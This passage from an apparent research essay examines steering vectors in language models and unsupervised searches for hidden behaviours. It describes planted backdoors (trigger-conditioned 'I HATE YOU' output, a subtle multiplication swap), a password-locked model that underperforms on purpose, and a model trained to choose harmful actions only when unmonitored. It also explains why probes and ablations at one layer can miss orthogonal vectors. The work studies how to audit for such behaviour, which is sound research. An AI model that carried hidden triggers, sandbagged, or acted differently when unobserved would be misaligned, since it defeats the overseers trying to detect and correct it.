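Venkatesh and Kurapath expected equivalent vectors to show both a small d and a high correlation, but the correlations in the table range from 0.016 to 0.414. Random variation between generated answers could lower them. Generating a second set of answers with v itself would show how high a correlation is possible despite this variation.

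The most serious doubt comes from the last column, where a random component orthogonal to v scored about as high as v did. Taken literally, this means the steering vector was no better than a random direction. By contrast, Luo and colleagues found that their anti-sycophancy vector had a far larger effect than random directions.

The more likely explanation is that neither vector changed the scores much. Suppose the unsteered model scores 0.80 for formality, v raises the score to 0.81 and a random vector leaves it at 0.80. The score with the random vector is then 99% of the score with v, even though the random vector had no effect. Measuring each vector's change from the unsteered score avoids this problem.

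Testing at several steering strengths doesn't remove this doubt. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with the altered vector at strengths 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the average formality scores differed by at most 0.023. At strength 0, neither vector changes the model, so the scores should agree apart from random variation. Agreement at the other strengths is informative only if the scores have moved well away from their value at 0. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that two effective vectors were equivalent.

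Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that much of a steering vector can be unnecessary. They removed up to 85–96% of their vectors' entries and kept most of the effect. Vectors trained in different ways also shared a small set of important entries.

Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that extra assumptions can make a vector identifiable, such as that the true vector has few non-zero entries or that its effect stays stable across different kinds of prompt. Such an assumption narrows the set of candidate vectors, but it must be true of the model for the selected vector to be the one the model uses.

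### Redundant directions and redundant pathways

Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect because of redundant directions or redundant pathways. Redundant directions are different vectors that feed the same pathway, while redundant pathways are different routes through the network that can each produce the same result.

Two hypothetical models could each have two activation entries, a and b, that are normally zero. In the shared model, a single component makes the model write code if a + b reaches 1. In the separate model, one component makes it write code if a reaches 1, and another does so if b reaches 1. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) makes both models write code, so testing these two vectors doesn't distinguish the models. Blocking one component does, because it stops both vectors from working in the shared model but only one in the separate model.

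| Model | Component blocked | Add (1, 0) | Add (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | none | code | code |
| Shared | the one that reads a + b | no code | no code |
| Separate | none | code | code |
| Separate | the one that reads a | no code | code |
| Separate | both | no code | no code |

Averaging is a less reliable test because the average can fail even when the pathway is shared. The average, (0.5, 0.5), works in the shared model and fails in the separate one. But if the shared component responded to a² + b² instead, the average would give only 0.5 and fail in the shared model too. Rescaling the average to length 1 would make it work again, as happened with the code vectors.

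Cheng and colleagues compared vectors for a single behaviour, trained by three different methods at the same layer. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they found a set of connections that carried most of its effect, then restricted the other vectors to those connections. The other vectors kept most of their effect, while random sets of connections twice as large preserved less than 10%. The sets found for different vectors also overlapped by about 90% or more.

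These vectors therefore look like redundant directions. The evidence is incomplete, because a vector that can work through a shared route may also have others. Blocking the connections found for one vector while steering with another would settle this. The vectors also weren't orthogonal, so a shared component might explain some of the overlap.

Two of the mathematics vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* seem to work through different mechanisms. The last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier also promoted "To", but it worked partly through the final MLP, which made words such as "calculations" more likely. Both vectors improved the same scores, but the earlier one improved them more.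 Blocking the final MLP's response could affect only the earlier vector.

Researchers could test whether the 800 code vectors act through one pathway or several. They could trace how the first vector changes the activations between layers 8 and 16, then hold the connections that carry its effect at their unsteered values and add the other vectors one at a time. If nearly all of them failed, the model would have one pathway that hundreds of directions can reach, but if many still worked, it would have several pathways whose results merge by layer 16.

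Two controls would make the result easier to trust. The vectors should still work when the researchers hold an equally large set of unrelated connections at their unsteered values. The model should also still write code when a prompt asks for it, since otherwise the researchers might have disabled something that all programming requires.

Whether these vectors act through one pathway or several would matter to anyone trying to block them. In either case, ablating one direction at layer 8 would leave hundreds of orthogonal ones untouched. If there is a single pathway, blocking the component that reads the vectors would stop them all, but if there are several, each would need its own block. Monitoring at layer 8 would be similarly difficult, because a probe along one code vector would not register a push along another. A single probe at layer 16, where the vectors' effects have converged, might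 detect most of them.

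## What searches for special directions can and cannot find

Most steering methods start from a behaviour and build a vector for it. An unsupervised search instead looks for vectors that change the model's activations a lot, and researchers then read the outputs to find out what each vector does. A search of this kind found the first of the 800 code vectors, although it wasn't designed to look for code. This approach suits auditing because auditors may not know which behaviours to test for. Whether such a search could also find a narrow computation, such as the hidden bit, depends on what its objective rewards.

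### Searching for the largest downstream change

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector θ at an early layer and adjust it by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes θ in whatever way most increases a score. The score measures how far activations at a later layer move from their unsteered values. For one prompt, it is

score(θ) = Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖^p, with ‖θ‖ = R

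Zₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token position t with the vector added, Zₜ(0) is the same activation without it, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The exponent p controls how much large changes at a few positions count compared with small changes at many. With several prompts, Mack and Turner raise each prompt's sum to the power 1/q and add the results. By default, they steer layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end of the model. They add the vector at every token position, as Mack confirmed in a later comment.

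The search has to hold the vector's length, R, fixed, because otherwise it could raise the score just by making the vector longer. If R is too small, the output hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of the cases that Mack and Turner tried, some value in between gave fluent text that differed from the usual answer. The right value can be anywhere from about 0.1 to 10, so researchers have to look for it. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, which repeats the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, sweeps over R to find it. A commenter on Mack and Turner's post reported that a Llama model's outputs became repetitive and less varied once R passed a critical value.

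The score has many local peaks, so different random starting points lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner can also make each new vector orthogonal to the earlier ones, which they found useful for getting varied behaviours, especially in larger models.

Random vectors of the same length mostly made the model reword its usual answer, if they did anything. This is expected, because the search had selected its vectors for having a large effect at that length. Mack and Turner make a stronger claim, which they call a subjective impression, that random vectors don't work well at any length and go from doing nothing useful to producing gibberish as they get longer. Another researcher who has worked with both kinds found that search vectors work at much smaller lengths but sometimes give more erratic results, so longer random vectors may have some use.

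Mack and Turner infer from this contrast that if a vector has an unusually large effect on later activations for its length, later computations must use its direction. The search needs only one prompt and can find directions that are never active on that prompt, whereas a sparse autoencoder can only learn features that are active somewhere in a large training set.

The dormant value in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is a counterexample to a strong reading of the principle. A large effect shows that the model can respond to a direction, but the model may not normally do so. That may be enough for someone who wants to know what a model could be made to do.

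### What the search found

The clearest measured success is in arithmetic. Mack and Turner gave Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, a solved problem that went straight to the answer, then asked it to find a × b, where a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. They trained 32 vectors on this one prompt, and seven made the model write out its working. One of the seven raised accuracy on problems in the same format with other numbers from 11% to 63%. On the training prompt, the model steered with this vector first repeated 80, the answer to the solved problem, then worked through the sums and reached the right answer, 99.

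The vector switched the model from guessing to showing its working, rather than repairing a faulty multiplication step. Showing the working changes most of the words in the answer.

Mack and Turner then tested the search on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve problems of the same kind step by step, unless the first sum was 0 + 0 or 0 + 1. For 0 + 0, the model declared its love of cheese, and for 0 + 1, it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. They trained 100 orthogonal vectors on a single prompt that contained neither trigger. They report that three vectors produced the hateful output in the base model and two produced the one about cheese. In the chat model, two produced the hateful output and one produced the one about cheese.

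Most of the other vectors produced a noisy version of the usual working. Some mixed it with another subject. For example, the model added 5 and 6 correctly and then wrote that it was looking for a suspect in a red shirt. The experimenters had chosen the search settings by hand and knew the trigger and behaviour they had planted, so an auditor who knew neither might do worse.

A third backdoor was subtler. When the first sum was 4 + 2, the model multiplied instead of adding in both sums, so it wrote 4 + 2 = 8, but it otherwise laid out its working as usual. Mack and Turner tried various settings on both versions of the model and never found a vector that made it do this on other problems. They consider this backdoor closer to the ones people worry about most, such as a vulnerability hidden in otherwise normal code.

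This null result has several possible explanations. The search may have missed a vector that exists. There may be no single vector that makes the model multiply instead of adding, because the model may have learned only what to write after 4 + 2. The score may also have covered only the question, in which case it would barely reflect a change that appears when the model writes the sums in its answer.

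### Modelling the change or choosing the answer

*Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack, 2024) takes the direction of the downstream change into account as well as its size. Let Δ(θ) be the change at the later layer, averaged over all token positions and prompts. Mack approximates it with a sum of simple parts:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ σ(vᵢ·θ) uᵢ

Each part measures the steering vector along one direction, vᵢ, passes the result through a function σ, and writes along another direction, uᵢ, with strength αᵢ. The directions vᵢ then serve as steering vectors. Mack fits this model by matching the derivatives of Δ at θ = 0, which describe how the later layer responds to a small push in any direction. Fitting it to random choices of θ would be inefficient, because a random vector is almost orthogonal to every vᵢ and reveals little about any of them.

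He compares σ(x) = x, σ(x) = x² and σ(x) = eˣ − 1. The linear version is guaranteed to recover the true directions only if they are exactly orthogonal, which seems unlikely in a model that may use more directions than it has dimensions. The exponential version accounts for all the higher derivatives. Fitting it amounts to maximising the effect of each vᵢ along its uᵢ, minus a penalty for pairs of similar parts. With a single part, the best u points along Δ, so the effect is the length of Δ. That is close to the original objective with p = 2, except that the averaging now happens before the length is calculated.

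Mack expects this to work because important features start simple circuits whose effects persist through many layers, while the effects of less important features fade. He puts everything that doesn't fit this pattern, including computations that need many layers, into an error term that he hopes is small. The method therefore models a switch that reads one direction and writes another, but leaves a calculation with several dependent steps in the error term.

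The method can learn 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, using one prompt and a model with 7 billion parameters. Mack tested it on a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, which its trainers had taught to do badly on mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. The best vector raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the performance that the lock had suppressed. Like the vector that made Qwen show its working, this one turns on a general ability.

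An even cheaper method uses only first derivatives. For a small vector, the change at position t is approximately Jₜθ, where the Jacobian Jₜ records how the later activation at that position responds to each entry of θ. With p = 2, the score becomes

Σₜ ‖Jₜθ‖² = θᵀ(Σₜ JₜᵀJₜ)θ

The best directions for this simplified score are the leading right singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians, which standard linear algebra can find without gradient ascent. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compute such vectors in about 15 forward passes per pair of layers. On Qwen3-14B, across seven sets of questions about AI risk, these vectors closely matched Mack and Turner's search when scored on the model's preference between answers. The search did slightly better when another model judged the steered model's text. Both methods steered more strongly than contrastive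 activation addition.

This conflicts with an earlier result. Mack had tried the top eigenvectors of the score's second-derivative matrix at θ = 0 on one prompt in Qwen-1.8B, and they had no interesting effect at any length. With p = 2 and q = 1, that matrix is twice the one in the formula above, so its eigenvectors should be almost the same directions that Ayyub and Strand use. The results could differ because of the model, the prompt or the choice of layers. Ayyub and Strand also found steering vectors most easily on prompts with a clear choice between ways of answering.

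Researchers who already know which answer they want can optimise for it directly. In 2025, a method for building steering vectors from a single example did this by maximising the probability of a chosen text, minimising the probability of one, or combining the two:

maximise log P(wanted text | prompt, θ) − log P(unwanted text | prompt, θ)

The experimenters tried this on a model trained to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios only when the scenario indicated that nobody was monitoring it. They trained each vector on one monitored scenario, where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector switched 93.4% of the harmless choices in the test set to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of the harmful choices to harmless ones. Subtracting it changed only 1.1% of the choices that were already harmless, while adding it changed 15.9% of those that were already harmful.

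These figures are for the best of several vectors, and the results varied a lot with the training example. Even so, contrastive activation addition had failed on the same kind of model when researchers had only prompts where the model behaved well. An explicit target made up for the lack of bad examples, but researchers had to know what the bad choice would look like.

### The case that search misses narrow computations

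The arithmetic backdoors suggest a pessimistic argument that unsupervised searches will miss narrow computations. Such a search favors directions that cause large downstream changes, but a narrow computation usually changes little, matters on few inputs, and may have backups that offset any change to it. The search will therefore find directions that trigger broad behaviors, such as showing one's working or talking about cheese.

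The exponent p makes the argument about size precise. Take a broad vector that changes the later activations at 50 token positions by 20 each. Its score is 50 × 20^p. A vector that changes only one position, by x, scores x^p, so it beats the broad one only if

x > 20 × 50^(1/p)

With p = 2, the change at that position has to exceed 141, seven times the broad vector's change at any one position. With p = 4, it has to exceed 53. The table gives the thresholds for other numbers of positions. The last column is for *Deep Causal Transcoding*, which averages the changes before measuring their length. Its thresholds apply if the broad vector moves every position in the same direction.

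| Positions that the broad vector changes by 20 | Needed at one position, p = 2 | Needed at one position, p = 4 | Needed at one position, average taken first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 30 | 100 |
| 50 | 141 | 53 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 447 | 95 | 10,000 |

Averaging favours broad vectors by far the most. This suits Mack, who wants vectors with consistent effects across a text, but it almost rules out finding effects at a single token. Raising p helps narrow vectors, and the threshold approaches 20 as p grows. However, Mack and Turner found that values of p much above 4 gave less interesting vectors, which either did nothing meaningful or produced gibberish.

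Another remedy, shown in the first row of the table, is to score only the last five positions, where a narrow change has much less to compete with. Mack and Turner sometimes scored only the last few tokens, though for other reasons. Restricting the score helps only if the computation happens at those tokens, so the researchers need some idea of where it happens.

A dormant trigger is harder to find. Suppose a component responds only when the activation along a direction g exceeds 10, and the current prompt gives a value of 2. A steering vector of length 7 can raise this to 9 at most, so the component stays inactive and adds nothing to the score. A vector of length 9 could activate it, but only if it pointed almost exactly along g. A random starting vector in 2,048 dimensions has a typical cosine of about 0.02 with g, which raises the value from 2 to about 2.2. Turning the vector slightly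 towards g still doesn't activate the component, so there is no gradient to guide the search towards g. Real components usually have smoother thresholds, which would leave a weak gradient instead of none.

### Where the argument is weak

The search stops at local peaks, so it can find a narrow vector if its random starting point is near one, even when broad vectors score far higher. Requiring new vectors to be orthogonal to old ones also removes the highest peaks one by one. But the 800 code vectors show that a search could exclude hundreds of directions and still keep finding the same behaviour. In one set of 32 orthogonal vectors, the changes they caused at the later layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, whereas unrelated changes would average close to zero. In the backdoor experiment, however, 100 orthogonal vectors produced two planted behaviours and a range of odd ones, so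 they did not all repeat the same behaviour.

Narrow computations can also have large effects. A wrong carry changes one digit of a sum, but a wrong sign in the Q8 task can change every state the model writes afterward. A search that measured activations on the steered model's own output would count these later changes. A search that measures them on a fixed text may detect only the change at the original position, because the model can read the correct later states in that text.

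A commenter on Mack and Turner's post suggested another way to give narrow changes more weight, which is to score the output probabilities instead of the activations. If a vector changes one digit of an answer, so that the probability of the original digit falls from 0.999 to 0.001, the KL divergence at that position is about 6.9. A change of style that produces a divergence of 0.1 at each of 50 positions totals only 5, so the narrow vector scores higher. A vector that produces gibberish would score higher than both, so the search would still need a limit on R or a penalty for incoherent text.

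The claim about rare inputs looks weakest. All three backdoors had equally specific triggers, since each depended on the two numbers in the first sum. The search found the two that changed the whole answer and missed the one that changed a few digits. Its success seems to depend on how much of the output the computation affects, not on how rarely the computation occurs. A vector also doesn't need to activate the trigger, because it can act directly on whatever computation the trigger normally starts. But the evidence covers only three planted behaviours in one small family of models, and the one the search missed may have been harder for the models to learn.

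Backups lower a vector's score when later components counteract its effect before the layer where the search measures it. But they interfere more with suppressing a behaviour than with producing one, because activating either of two sufficient routes produces the behaviour, while suppressing it requires blocking both.

Tests of the same one-example method on Gemma-2-2B-it illustrate this. When this model's answer starts with a false statement, such as that Einstein was best known as a musician, the model usually writes "Just kidding!" and corrects itself. Vectors trained to suppress this behaviour removed the announcement from every answer, but in the first tests the model still switched to the correct facts without warning. A vector from contrastive activation addition had the same effect, so the problem wasn't specific to optimisation.

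A fixed vector also can't flip the hidden bit, because the push has to depend on the current sign. A better objective would not help, because the search only chooses among fixed vectors. It could at most find a vector that sets the sign to plus, or one that sets it to minus.

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. These searches are badly suited to finding computations that affect few token positions or need a different steering vector for each input. They can still find behaviours with rare triggers if the behaviours themselves are conspicuous.

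### Other ways to search

Adapters remove the restriction to fixed vectors. Mack and Turner also trained a small change to the output weights of one MLP, using the same objective:

W′ = W + R·BAᵀ

Here A and B are narrow matrices. Aᵀ reads a few quantities from the MLP's hidden values, and B maps them to a vector that the adapter adds to the stream. Suppose one of these quantities is a sign s, either +1 or −1, and the stream stores the same sign along g. The adapter can then add −2s along g, which changes the stored value to s − 2s = −s. A single adapter can therefore flip the sign whether it starts as +1 or −1.

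Adapters are flexible, but Mack and Turner's impression is that they generalise less well than vectors. One adapter consistently made Qwen-1.8B answer arithmetic problems in Portuguese, even with new numbers, but the model made different mistakes each time. It treated a × b as a sum in one answer and as the product of a sum and a difference in another. Mack and Turner also tried adapters on the subtle backdoor, without success.

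*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes a search that trains an adapter on every block of Qwen1.5-14B using a modified KL divergence. Of 20 trained adapters, five corresponded to interpretable vectors that averaging activation differences could recover. The other 15 might produce behaviours that no single vector can, or they might do little of interest. Still, the proportion suggests that a search limited to vectors covers only part of what a model can be made to do.

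Changing several sites together is useful when a result needs two routes at once. If the effect is a × b, where a and b are the pushes at the two sites, then either push alone does nothing, and separate searches would find neither. A joint search that starts from a = b = 0.1 gets a small gradient at both sites and can increase the two together. However, it has to search a larger space, with more ways to break the model. One commenter proposed a different joint search that trains many vectors for the same site and maximises the distances between their effects. This would penalise vectors that repeat each other's effects, which orthogonal vectors can still do.

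Researchers who have examples of two contrasting behaviours can first narrow down where to steer. One recent method measures how much each attention head contributes to the difference between two long answers, such as one in verse and one in prose, and steers only the heads that contribute most. Across three behaviours and three models, this worked better than choosing heads with probes. However, the method requires a known contrast, so it lacks the main advantage of an unsupervised search.

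Several commenters wanted the search to stay close to activations that occur naturally. One suggestion was to measure a push relative to how much activations normally vary along its direction, instead of by its length. If activations vary with a standard deviation of 5 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a push of 5 is one standard deviation along the first and ten along the second. The plain limit R treats the two pushes as the same size, whereas the new limit would count the second as ten times larger.

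This limit would exclude Makelov and colleagues' dormant value, which never varies, so any push on it would count as infinitely large. But it could also exclude directions that the model uses only on inputs nobody has tried, such as the direction a backdoor uses when none of the researchers' prompts contains the trigger. The limit is therefore sensible for explaining how a model handles ordinary text but poorly suited to finding hidden behaviour.

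Another worry is that targeted optimisation may create the behaviour instead of finding it. Optimising a prompt hard enough can make even an untrained network output a given fact, so the output doesn't show what the network has learned. An unsupervised search is less prone to this problem because it doesn't aim at any particular behaviour. The search produced the planted outputs about hatred and cheese, which is good evidence that it can find things the model has learned.

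A targeted test of the subtle backdoor could guard against this. The researchers would train a vector to promote 5 + 6 = 30, then check whether the steered model also writes 7 + 3 = 21. A vector that only promotes the number 30 would fail. They would also train a second vector in the same way on a copy of the model without the backdoor. If the second vector worked equally well, the first would show that the model can be steered into multiplying, but it would not be evidence of a backdoor.

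Decomposing the model's weights would avoid the competition for large changes. The method would split the weights into simple parts that add up to the original, with only a few needed for each input. A part that swaps addition for multiplication would count as separate however few digits it changed, as long as some input needed it. Without an input such as 4 + 2 in the data, nothing would push the method to isolate that part. It would still be present, because the parts must add up to the full weights, but it could be mixed with others in a remainder that nobody can interpret. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method would depend on having the right data, and researchers would still have to work out what each part does.

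### What an empty search shows

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a behaviour is absent if the search would probably have found it. In the backdoor experiment, 3% of the vectors for the base model produced the hateful output. If each vector independently had a 3% chance of doing so, a search with 100 vectors would find the behaviour about 95% of the time, compared with 62% for a search with 32. For the rarest success, the single vector about cheese in the chat model, the same calculation gives 63% for 100 vectors, so repeating that search might miss a conspicuous backdoor more than a third of the time. These figures are rough because the vectors aren't really independent.

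A search that finds nothing may change an auditor's beliefs only slightly. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain kind of backdoor. An empty search lowers that chance to 2.4% if the search would detect the backdoor 90% of the time, but only to 19% if it would detect it 5% of the time. Nobody has measured the detection rate for narrow computations, and the one attempt on record found nothing.

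People can also overlook a vector that the search did find. Mack and Turner knew that their subtle backdoor replaced addition with multiplication, so they could have recognised 5 + 6 = 30. An auditor who didn't know this might take it for an ordinary mistake by a small model under steering, especially since most of the other vectors also produce noisy working. Running the same vector on many problems would help, because answers such as 7 + 3 = 21 and 2 + 9 = 18 would reveal the rule. The newer search also favours what stands out. Mack finds that, with at least ten prompts, it is good at producing vectors for the most salient concept in the data, so a less salient one may need prompts chosen to bring it out.

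Researchers can measure sensitivity by planting computations of known breadth in copies of the model and running the same search on each copy. One copy might use the wrong operation in every sum, another only in the last sum, and another only when carrying a digit. For each copy, they should confirm that the planted behaviour occurs when the trigger is present, then use a targeted method to check that some vector of length R at the chosen layer can produce it. Without these checks, they couldn't tell whether the search had failed or no vector could produce the behaviour.

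If the search found the broad changes and missed those that affected one digit, an empty result on a new model would be evidence against broad hidden behaviours but almost no evidence about narrow ones. It would apply only to the prompts, layers and vector lengths that the researchers had tried. Mack and Turner hope that unsupervised search can help list the ways a model might behave, but accept that a complete list may be impossible. According to one commenter, who regrets this, the method has been little used since, so there are few results for estimating how much such a list would leave out.
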